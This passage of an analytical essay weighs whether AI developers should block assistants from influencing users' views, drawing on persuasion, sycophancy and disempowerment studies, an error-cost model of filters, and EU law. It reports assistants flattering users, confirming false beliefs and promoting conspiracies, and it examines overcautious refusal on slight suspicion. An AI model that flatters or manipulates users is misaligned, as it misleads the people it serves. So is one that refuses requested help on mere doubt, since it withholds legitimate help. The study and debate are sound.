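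This result weakens the argument that covert influence should be blocked because it works. An assistant that quietly slants its remarks about the economy may have very little effect. The result is less reassuring about subjects that come up more often. Economic policy probably comes up now and then in most people's conversations, but a user who is unhappy at home might discuss their marriage every evening. The worry about close elections also remains, since 1 point could decide one.

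Developers also have a reason to block covert influence even if it usually fails. A salesman who lies about a car's mileage wrongs the customer even if the customer buys a different car. Manipulation may similarly wrong people by trying to get around their judgement, whether or not it succeeds. This reason comes from respect for autonomy, so people who object to blocks on grounds of autonomy should accept a block on covert influence.

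On these figures, a training penalty on changes in users' opinions would be about ten times larger for the open conversation than for the eight weeks of covert argument, even though users can recognise an open attempt to persuade them, argue back, and leave.

### Telling people what the assistant is doing

In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the open conversation was entirely about the policy, whereas the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up. The two conditions differed in the amount of arguing as well as in its openness, so the experiment doesn't show that influence gets weaker when it is hidden.

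*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) gives better evidence about openness. Participants discussed one of 60 British policy proposals with a persuasive chatbot. When the researchers disclosed that the chatbot was meant to persuade, its effect fell by at least 2 points on every proposal. A bare label made little difference. The agreement across proposals is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the statistical method pulls each estimate towards the average. The researchers had also chosen proposals on which AI models had already been persuasive.

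The result fits the view that manipulation depends on concealment, since participants apparently discounted what they heard once they knew its purpose. It also suggests that developers could let an assistant persuade users if it discloses that it is doing so, instead of blocking persuasion. Disclosure would add little for Amina, who asked her assistant to talk her out of leaving her nursing course and so already knows its aim.

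People may be less careful with an argument simply because they believe it comes from an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed everyday questions, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to a chatbot and others that they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more.

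Tomaino attributes this to people's assumptions about AI. Participants in pilot studies thought a chatbot's opinion was fixed, or that it couldn't really hold one, so they saw little point in trying to change it. Claire was in a similar position with her father, who argued for law school and wasn't open to her replies. A developer who permits persuasion might therefore want the assistant to ask for objections and concede the good ones. However, the studies used low-stakes questions, such as gym schedules, and people may defend their religion more vigorously.

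### Assistants that agree too readily

The argument from unavoidable influence starts from the premise that an assistant affects users whatever it does, even when it doesn't challenge them. Most of the relevant experiments are about sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with users or flatter them more than they deserve.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven AI models on 2,000 online forum posts whose writers described a quarrel and asked whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of them were. On average, the models told the writers they were not at fault in 51% of cases. Developers have since replaced those models, so the figure doesn't describe today's assistants.

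The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. After eight rounds of conversation, people in the sycophantic group rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They still rated the sycophantic model higher for quality and were more willing to use it again.

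The experiment measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised. It also had no control group that talked to neither model, so part of the difference may come from the other model making people doubt themselves. Either way, the two assistants left users with different views of the same quarrel, even though users might find both helpful.

Cheng and colleagues point out that a neutral reply can work as silent approval. If a user says "I think X. What should I do?" and the assistant goes straight to suggestions, it has accepted X. But their main measurements covered only explicit approval, so they don't show how much an assistant would influence users if it merely avoided challenging their views.

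*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing restraint. The three-week study had 1,364 American participants in four groups. Three groups discussed personal matters with an assistant every other day, and the fourth had no assistant. One group's assistant was agreeable, another's was challenging, and the third's was neutral. The neutral assistant presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, much as OpenAI's 2024 draft required.

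People who used the agreeable assistant felt surer of their views than people who used the challenging one, but not significantly surer than people who used the neutral one. This gives the premise some support, because it suggests that leaving out the challenge affected what users thought. The neutral and agreeable assistants may still have different effects, since a study can miss a small difference.

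Over the three weeks, users of the agreeable assistant also became more inclined than the neutral group to ask the AI for advice relative to friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people. These differences are small, but the assistant produced them without arguing for anything, and a rule against changing users' minds would probably not cover them.

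Other experiments complicate the claim that agreeable assistants make people overconfident. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants' confidence rose by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between sycophantic assistants and an objective one. According to *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations about politics made people less confident for up to 21 days, and researchers found no strengthening even when they told the AI to strengthen people's views. Perhaps people accept reassurance more readily about a quarrel they want to be right about than about housing policy. A developer can't assume that the same behaviour will have the same effect on every topic.

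*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* also reports that people rated the objective assistant 3.66 out of 5 for respectfulness on average, and the most sycophantic one 4.47. An assistant that users find respectful may therefore just be telling them they are right. These ratings can't settle whether the developer trusts users to judge for themselves, which is what the autonomy objection is about.

### What people choose when they can compare

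Premise 2 of the argument from authority is that some users would welcome the influence a block prevents. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to the agreeable, neutral and challenging assistants, without labels and in random order, and then pick the one they would most want to keep talking to. Most (54.6%) chose the agreeable assistant, mainly because they felt that it understood them and was easy to talk to. People who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to mention objective advice.

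A large minority wanted something other than agreement, which fits the premise. But the result doesn't support the idea that most users want an assistant that argues with them. Users may also want different things on different days. Someone who prefers a sympathetic assistant after a bad week at work might want a harsh one before a job interview.

The majority's choice also tests the objector's consistency, because these people are as entitled to go unchallenged as Ruth was when she had heard enough about her nursing course. The objector can still say that people should know what they are choosing. These participants chose between unlabelled assistants after short conversations, and nobody had told them how three weeks with the agreeable one might affect them.

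### A million and a half conversations with Claude

Experiments show how assistants can influence people, but not how often they do so in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The team used Claude models to classify the conversations so that nobody had to read them. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

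They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Researchers can rarely see any of this in a transcript, so they mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead to one of these results. They distinguished three kinds:

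- **Reality distortion.** The assistant might lead the user to false beliefs, for example by confirming that neighbours are spying on them.
- **Value judgement distortion.** The user hands moral judgements to the assistant, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion.** The user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values. Some users had Claude write every message to a romantic interest, with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending it.

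Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would still produce about 76,000 cases daily. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle were much riskier than average. About 8% of them had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

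The measure depends partly on judgements that proponents of the autonomy objection dispute. In one part of the study, Sharma and colleagues counted a direct answer as disempowering if the user had handed over a value judgement. They did not count refusing, asking for the user's consent, or turning the question back to the user's own values. By that standard, a frank answer to "Should I break up with him?" would count as disempowering even if the user had exercised her autonomy by asking for one. Sharma and colleagues accept that people can defer to others without being disempowered, so their rates are best read as showing how often harm could have occurred.

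The way the distortion happened is a stronger argument against a blanket block. In these conversations, Claude most often agreed enthusiastically with what users already believed, and users built on its agreement. It rarely invented false information. A rule against trying to change anyone's mind wouldn't have prevented this, because Claude was leaving users' views as they were or pushing them further in the same direction. The rule might even have stopped Claude from disputing a user's belief that their family was part of a conspiracy.

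### Approval at the time and regret afterwards

Claude users can rate conversations with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 rated conversations and found that those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs up more often than average. They couldn't tell how the same users would have rated a different reply, and people who rate conversations may not be typical users.

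Ratings were much lower when users seemed to have acted against their own values because of what Claude wrote, or to have adopted value judgements that weren't theirs. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted and come back upset, saying things like "it wasn't me". This looks like evidence that people approve of influence until they see its consequences.

The low ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret. Someone who has just complained that Claude made them do something stupid is unlikely to give it a thumbs up. Users who were pleased after acting on Claude's advice, or who regretted it but didn't return to say so, mostly wouldn't appear among these cases. So the low ratings can't show how often people regret following an assistant's advice.

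Ratings stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Most of these users kept believing what Claude had confirmed, even when they had ended relationships or lost money because of it. This matches Pettigrew's worry that influencing people can produce the approval that is supposed to justify the influence.

These findings support the case for blocking some kinds of influence. A developer who trains an assistant on immediate ratings may reward it for taking over people's judgement. Sharma and colleagues also tested the kind of model Anthropic uses to score replies in training. Picking the replies it scored highest had little effect on how common disempowering replies were, on prompts designed to invite them. Ordinary training therefore can't be relied on to solve the problem. A remedy could target false confirmation and ready-made decisions without affecting arguments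 that users ask for.

### Correcting false beliefs

Telling someone they are mistaken is one of the most useful ways to change their mind. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests how well assistants support people's agency, covers both avoiding value manipulation and correcting misinformation. An assistant could do both by correcting facts and leaving values alone. But under a strict block on influencing beliefs, it could avoid manipulating values only by giving up on correcting misinformation.

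ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports that fact-based conversations with a chatbot durably reduced belief in these theories and made people more favourable towards Jews. ADL, which campaigns against antisemitism, supported the study. Training that penalised lasting changes in belief would discourage such conversations.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) show in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* why a developer can't simply trust an assistant to change users' minds. They had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Models allowed to lie could substantially increase belief as well as reduce it, and arguing for the truth had no consistent advantage. Participants rated the model that promoted the conspiracy as more informative and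 more collaborative than the one that argued against it.

But telling the model to provide only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies, and a later correction reversed the damage. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. These results support blocking influence based on its accuracy. They also weaken the claim that developers need a crude rule because they can't separate good influence from bad, since they often can for factual claims. An accuracy rule helps less with Marta's request for pressure to stop smoking, because an assistant could bully her using only true statements about lung cancer.

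### Coaching people who want to change

Leila's case concerns influence on what people want, and trials offer less evidence about that. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes a six-week study of chatbots that coached people to be more physically active. The version designed to show empathy tended to do better on step counts, participants' intention to follow its advice, and how useful they found it. Participants also trusted it more.

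This suggests that a warmer manner may make coaching more effective, but the effects of empathy were not strong, and 18 participants didn't complete the six weeks. People who drop out of a fitness study are often those it isn't helping, so the results from those who stayed may make the chatbot look more effective than it was. Comparing two manners of coaching also doesn't measure how much the coaching itself changed anyone.

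Steps are also an imperfect measure of what Leila asked for. She could walk 10,000 steps a day because her assistant nags her, and still dislike it. To find out whether the assistant had helped her want to exercise, researchers would have to ask her, and ask again some months after the coaching stopped.

The role of trust is harder to judge. If people follow an AI coach's advice because its warmth makes them trust it, the warmth has influenced them without giving them a reason to exercise. If manipulation must be hidden or exploit a weakness, this isn't clearly manipulation, since people reasonably look for warmth in human coaches too. A developer would have more reason to worry if the assistant used that trust to sell a subscription.

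### People who didn't ask

Participants in persuasion experiments usually haven't asked anyone to change their minds. They have agreed to take part in a study, often for pay, and the researchers choose which side the model argues for. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, participants weren't told whether their partner was human. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, similarly complain that most studies measure attitude change under enforced exposure and leave out whether people consider the outreach legitimate.

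*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that studies make persuasion unusually easy because participants volunteer their attention, which limits what the experiments imply about ordinary life. One campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections found that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbots. Tadepalli also guesses that people who are willing to take part don't hold their beliefs very strongly, but Hackenburg and colleagues' models converted many people who had started out opposed.

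Like these participants, a user who asks for the best case against their own view is ready to read a long argument. The models' persuasive power is therefore probably more relevant to them than to a voter who deletes a campaign's messages, and a developer has good reason to make sure that what such a user reads is accurate. But unlike most of the participants, the user has chosen the subject and knows what the assistant is trying to do.

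The experiments can't show whether people like Amina and Leila would be glad afterward that their requests were granted. To find out, researchers could recruit people who already want an assistant to challenge or coach them, granting half of them their request at once and making the rest wait a few months. They could then compare how the two groups' views and habits had changed, show participants what the assistant had done, and ask whether they would make the same request again.

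## How strict a block should be when it also stops wanted change

Until researchers run a trial like that, developers have to set their rules without knowing how often people would be glad of the influence they asked for. A block that stops much manipulation will probably also stop some changes users want, and developers have to decide how many of those they are willing to stop.

### Two kinds of mistake

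A developer can err by letting manipulation through or by blocking a legitimate change, meaning one that respects the user's autonomy. For example, a block might stop Amina from hearing an argument she asked for, which might have persuaded her to stay on her nursing course. Let M be the harm of missing one manipulative exchange and L the harm of blocking one legitimate change, where harm includes everything bad about the mistake, such as any disrespect to the user. Correct decisions count as zero harm.

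Let p be the probability that an exchange is manipulative. Letting it through has an expected cost of pM, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)L. So blocking is better when

pM > (1 − p)L

Adding pL to both sides gives p(L + M) > L. The developer should therefore block when

p > L/(L + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If missing manipulation is nine times as bad as blocking wanted change, the threshold is 10%. The autonomy objection affects this decision through L. A developer who sees a blocked argument as a minor inconvenience will set L near zero and block on slight suspicion. If refusing Amina also insults her, L is higher, and the developer needs better evidence of manipulation before blocking.

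### Ten thousand exchanges

Suppose an assistant influences users in 10,000 exchanges, and 200 of these are manipulative. The developer's filter blocks 90% of the manipulative exchanges and 5% of the legitimate ones. That is 180 manipulative exchanges and 490 legitimate ones, so about 73% of the exchanges it blocks are legitimate. The share is this high because legitimate exchanges outnumber manipulative ones 49 to 1.

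The filter may still be worth having. Suppose M is 9. Without the filter, the total harm from the 200 manipulative exchanges is 1,800. With it, the total is 180 from the 20 it misses plus 490L from the wrong blocks, so the filter is better if L is below about 3.3. The table compares these totals with the total for a blanket block, which stops all 10,000 exchanges.

| Policy, with M = 9 | L = 0.01 | L = 1 | L = 5 |
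|---|---|---|---|
| No block | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Filter | 185 | 670 | 2,630 |
| Blanket block | 98 | 9,800 | 49,000 |

The blanket block is better than the filter only if missing one manipulative exchange is more than about 465 times as bad as blocking one legitimate change. It is better than no block at all only if the ratio is above 49. Some manipulation is that bad, such as talking a patient out of cancer treatment, but flattering someone into buying running shoes is not.

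### How good real filters are

*SCI-Defense* (2026) describes a detector about this accurate for a narrower task, spotting text written to push an item up an AI system's rankings. It catches about 90% of one kind of attack and 96% of another, and wrongly flags 1.2% of honest texts. At that false-alarm rate, the imaginary filter would block only 118 legitimate exchanges and would be worth having until L reached nearly 14. But the detector does well because the honest texts rarely use any persuasive device forcefully, whereas a good coach for smokers might use several.

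Results for persuasion in general are worse. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) reports an F1 of 41.8 for a classifier that looks for 23 persuasion techniques, with all the techniques pooled. F1 is a score out of 100 that is high only if a classifier finds most real cases and raises few false alarms. The imaginary filter's F1 is almost the same, at 41, but only because manipulation is so rare in the example. If half the exchanges were manipulative, it would score 92. A developer would also have to separate manipulation from legitimate persuasion, which the classifier doesn't attempt.

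Developers also don't know how well filters work in ordinary conversations. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) points out that earlier studies used simulated conversations or debates, although large-scale covert manipulation is most likely in everyday queries.

*Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) sets its threshold in words rather than as a number, telling a model to be very conservative and to answer "No" unless it is fully sure that a passage contains persuasion. A developer who gives an assistant the opposite instruction, to refuse whenever it is in doubt, assumes that L is very small compared with M. It would be better to state the ratio so that others could dispute it.

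### What a request changes

Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 exchanges began with a genuine request for persuasion, coaching or a challenge, and only 20 of these were manipulative. The probability of manipulation is 1% instead of 2%. The filter blocks 18 of these manipulative exchanges and 99 of the legitimate ones, so it is worth using only if L is below about 1.6. But L is probably higher for these users, because the developer is refusing them something they asked for.

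If L is 4 for users who asked and 2 for everyone else, filtering every exchange gives a total loss of 1,358, while filtering only the unrequested ones gives 1,124. The developer does better to exempt requests, although it will miss 18 more manipulative exchanges.

The filter might also make more mistakes about influence that users have requested. Marta asked for a coach who wouldn't accept excuses, and blunt coaching can look like bullying. If the filter wrongly stopped 20% of legitimate requests instead of 5%, it would be worth using on requested influence only if L were below about 0.4.

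All this assumes that users' requests are genuine and meet the conditions for valid consent. If the assistant led a user to make a request, that request is no evidence against manipulation.

### Whether one person's loss can pay for another's gain

In this calculation, a benefit to one user can make up for a loss to another. Hausman defends some nudges in a similar way. Policymakers can't know whether displaying healthier food more prominently will benefit any particular customer, but he thinks it will do little harm and probably benefit many people.

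A critic who believes in individual rights could accept this for cafeterias and reject it for Amina. If the developer refuses her because it thinks she can't cope with an argument, protecting a stranger from a swindle doesn't make up for the insult to her. Raising L doesn't meet this objection, since large enough benefits to other people would still outweigh any finite L. The critic would instead treat a genuine request as a limit on what the developer may do, and use the error-cost rule only for the remaining exchanges.

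A defender of strict blocks can answer that manipulation violates autonomy too. Exempting requests lets through 18 more manipulative exchanges, and the users in those exchanges also have rights. The defender can add that wronging someone is usually worse than failing to help them. On this view, a developer whose assistant manipulates a user has wronged that user, whereas a developer whose assistant withholds an argument from Amina has failed to help her but left her free to ask a friend.

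This is a serious reply, but it leaves out who bears the risk. The people the exemption exposes to manipulation are the ones who asked to be influenced. If the developer has told them honestly that about 1 in 100 requested exchanges goes wrong, they can decide whether the benefit is worth the risk, as they would with a human coach. In that case, the developer isn't sacrificing one group for another. The developer can't say this about users who never asked, so the defender's case for a strict filter is much stronger for them.

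The defender has three further reasons for setting M high: manipulation can be hard to detect, hard to reverse, and widespread.

A developer who relies on complaints will underestimate M, because people who have been manipulated often don't know it, while people who run into a block do and can complain. But manipulation that users can't detect may also get past the filter, which would make the filter less useful and a blanket block somewhat easier to defend. If the filter caught 45% of this manipulation instead of 90%, it would be worth using only while L was below about 1.7, and a blanket block would beat it at a ratio of about 85 instead of 465.

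The defender of the block can also argue that a refusal is usually easier to reverse than manipulation. If an assistant refuses a request, the user can ask elsewhere, but if it manipulates someone into leaving a marriage, that person may not be able to go back. A refusal can sometimes do lasting harm too, since Amina may lose her place on the course before she hears the argument that would have kept her there.

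Scale doesn't by itself change how strict a block should be. With a thousand times as many exchanges, the block wrongly allows a thousand times as many changes and wrongly stops a thousand times as many. Scale does matter if small harms combine, as they could when an assistant pushes millions of voters the same way. The harms of blocking can combine too, if every assistant leaves its users out of practice at answering objections.

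### When nobody knows how users would have changed

Suppose an assistant manipulates a user into giving up a plan to move to Portugal. The manipulation did her less harm than it seems if she would have lost interest by spring anyway, but a great deal if she would have built a happy life there. The harm of blocking a good argument for the move depends on the same unknown. So a developer with a poor model of how people's preferences change will estimate both M and L poorly.

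Asking users afterwards may not help much. Hausman stresses that people often make up their preferences when they have to choose. Employees whose firm enrols them in a pension may judge that they are better off enrolled, but they might have judged the opposite under a different default. Similarly, a developer could find that few users regret an exchange, whether or not it was manipulative. Users who never heard a blocked argument also can't say what they lost.

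Suppose the developer knows only that M is between 3 and 27 and that L is between 1 and 6. The filter breaks even at an L of 1.1 if M is 3, and at 9.9 if M is 27, so the developer can't tell whether to use it. The developer can still rule out a blanket block, because it beats having no block only when the ratio of M to L is above 49, and here the ratio is at most 27.

### Measures short of a blanket block

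The simplest alternative is for the assistant to ask first, as it could with Jonas. This answers the complaint that the developer has decided for him whose arguments he hears. But people may agree out of habit, especially if the assistant asks often.

Policymakers face a similar problem. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that a consumer law proposed by the European Commission would ban loot boxes (random prizes sold in video games) for minors and add an off switch for addictive features. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, complains that the proposal still leaves too much responsibility with users. A developer could reduce this problem by asking users only when the subject is important or the influence would be strong.

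A developer could also let the assistant persuade people as long as it discloses its aim. Users who object that a block stops them from judging arguments for themselves would then hear the arguments and have a reason to be on guard. Disclosure protects less against pressure that works even when users know its aim, such as a daily message about how disappointed a smoker's children must be.

Allowing reasons but not hidden methods gives Amina everything she asked for, but it is hard to decide which methods are hidden. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023) favour a broad definition that covers influence if the person is likely to be unaware of the attempt, of how it works, or of its effects on their decisions, values or beliefs. By that definition, a surgeon would be using a hidden method by quoting the survival figure to a patient who doesn't know that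 wording affects choices. Franklin and colleagues therefore also ask whether the technique significantly reduces people's capacity to act according to their values, which one well-chosen statistic probably doesn't. Under this rule, the alcoholic who asked for hidden methods still can't have them.

Permission can also have a time limit. Leila could let the assistant push her to exercise for eight weeks, after which it stops unless she renews. This respects her request without holding her to it long after her wishes have changed. But eight weeks of encouragement might make her want to renew. If she went two weeks without coaching before deciding, her decision would be better evidence of what she wants, though she might lose the habit in the meantime.

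Another approach is to train users' own judgement, which researchers call "boosting", a term Hausman takes from Till Grüne-Yanoff and Ralph Hertwig. A boost teaches people a skill and leaves them to decide when to use it. For example, an assistant could teach patients to restate "four out of five survive" as "one in five don't", so that a surgeon's choice of wording would affect them less. This answers the complaint that the developer treats users as permanently poor judges, and the skill also protects them from persuaders other than the assistant.

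Boosting still influences people, because someone has to choose which skills to teach. Hausman notes that Thaler and Sunstein's definition of a nudge is broad enough to include offering voters a course in decision theory. Boosting is also slow, and Amina wants an argument before she sends her letter.

Finally, a developer can set stricter limits for children and people in crisis. Manipulation is more likely to do them lasting harm, so M is higher and the threshold for blocking is lower. This answers adults who complain that the developer treats them like children. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* (2026) takes this approach to minors. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways likely to make minors emotionally dependent. By default, chatbots also couldn't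 reuse what a minor had told them in earlier conversations, except where safety required it. Without that exception, a chatbot could be unable to take into account that a child had mentioned suicide the night before.

Roeingh points out that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. A 17-year-old who wants to argue about religion could reasonably resent limits meant for much younger children. Crises are harder to identify than ages, and looking for them could mean monitoring every user's mood.

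### What EU law prohibits

The EU already bans some manipulative AI, but its ban is far narrower than a blanket block. The prohibition is in Article 5 of the AI Act, a 2024 law, and has been in force since February 2, 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator. It applies to selling or using an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

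- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People therefore make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The AI Act's ban doesn't cover lawful persuasion. The European Commission's nonbinding *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) describe lawful persuasion as being open about the system's objectives, giving accurate information, and supporting people's ability to weigh it. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason. An assistant that gives an honest case against a user's opinion can easily meet this description, so a developer can't cite the ban as a reason to refuse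 to provide one.

The ban could still encourage companies to block too much. Regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for violating it, but the company pays no fine for refusing Amina, so it may be stricter than its users would want. The Commission partly addresses this by interpreting the ban narrowly.

The Commission gives consent some weight. For example, it doesn't consider an AI system manipulative for using subliminal techniques to help people learn a foreign language faster, if the system is transparent and users freely agree to it. This is close to Wilkinson and Sunstein's view that people can consent to methods they won't notice at the time. But *Recital 29*, in the Act's preamble, recognises that people may be aware of a technique and still be unable to resist it.

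The preamble also protects lawful medical treatment that follows medical standards, such as explicit consent. In 2023 the European Parliament had proposed putting an exception for approved therapy in the ban itself, if patients gave specific informed consent. Franklin and colleagues urged caution because the EU's medicines agency didn't regulate digital therapies.

The Commission also gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. It places the chatbot outside the ban because any discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. It doesn't consider whether the users agreed to the techniques. If they did, the chatbot resembles the one Marta wanted, though she asked for open pressure. If they didn't, it changed what they wanted by bypassing their judgement, and someone who cares about autonomy should object even if every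 user ends up healthier. The ban doesn't protect these users because it requires significant harm, though other EU laws might still apply.

Franklin and colleagues had also warned that a ban on distorting behaviour could miss a system that changes people's preferences now and their behaviour much later. They wanted the Act to cover preferences directly. The Commission's guidelines mention the formation of opinions and beliefs, but the ban still requires a decision that the person wouldn't otherwise have made.

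The proposed Digital Fairness Act would go further for businesses by prohibiting any trader from running an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). It would also recognise that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable, whatever their age or health (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, 2026). The European Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on it. If they adopt it, a company whose assistant pressures a newly bereaved user into a subscription could break the law even if the user loses very little money.
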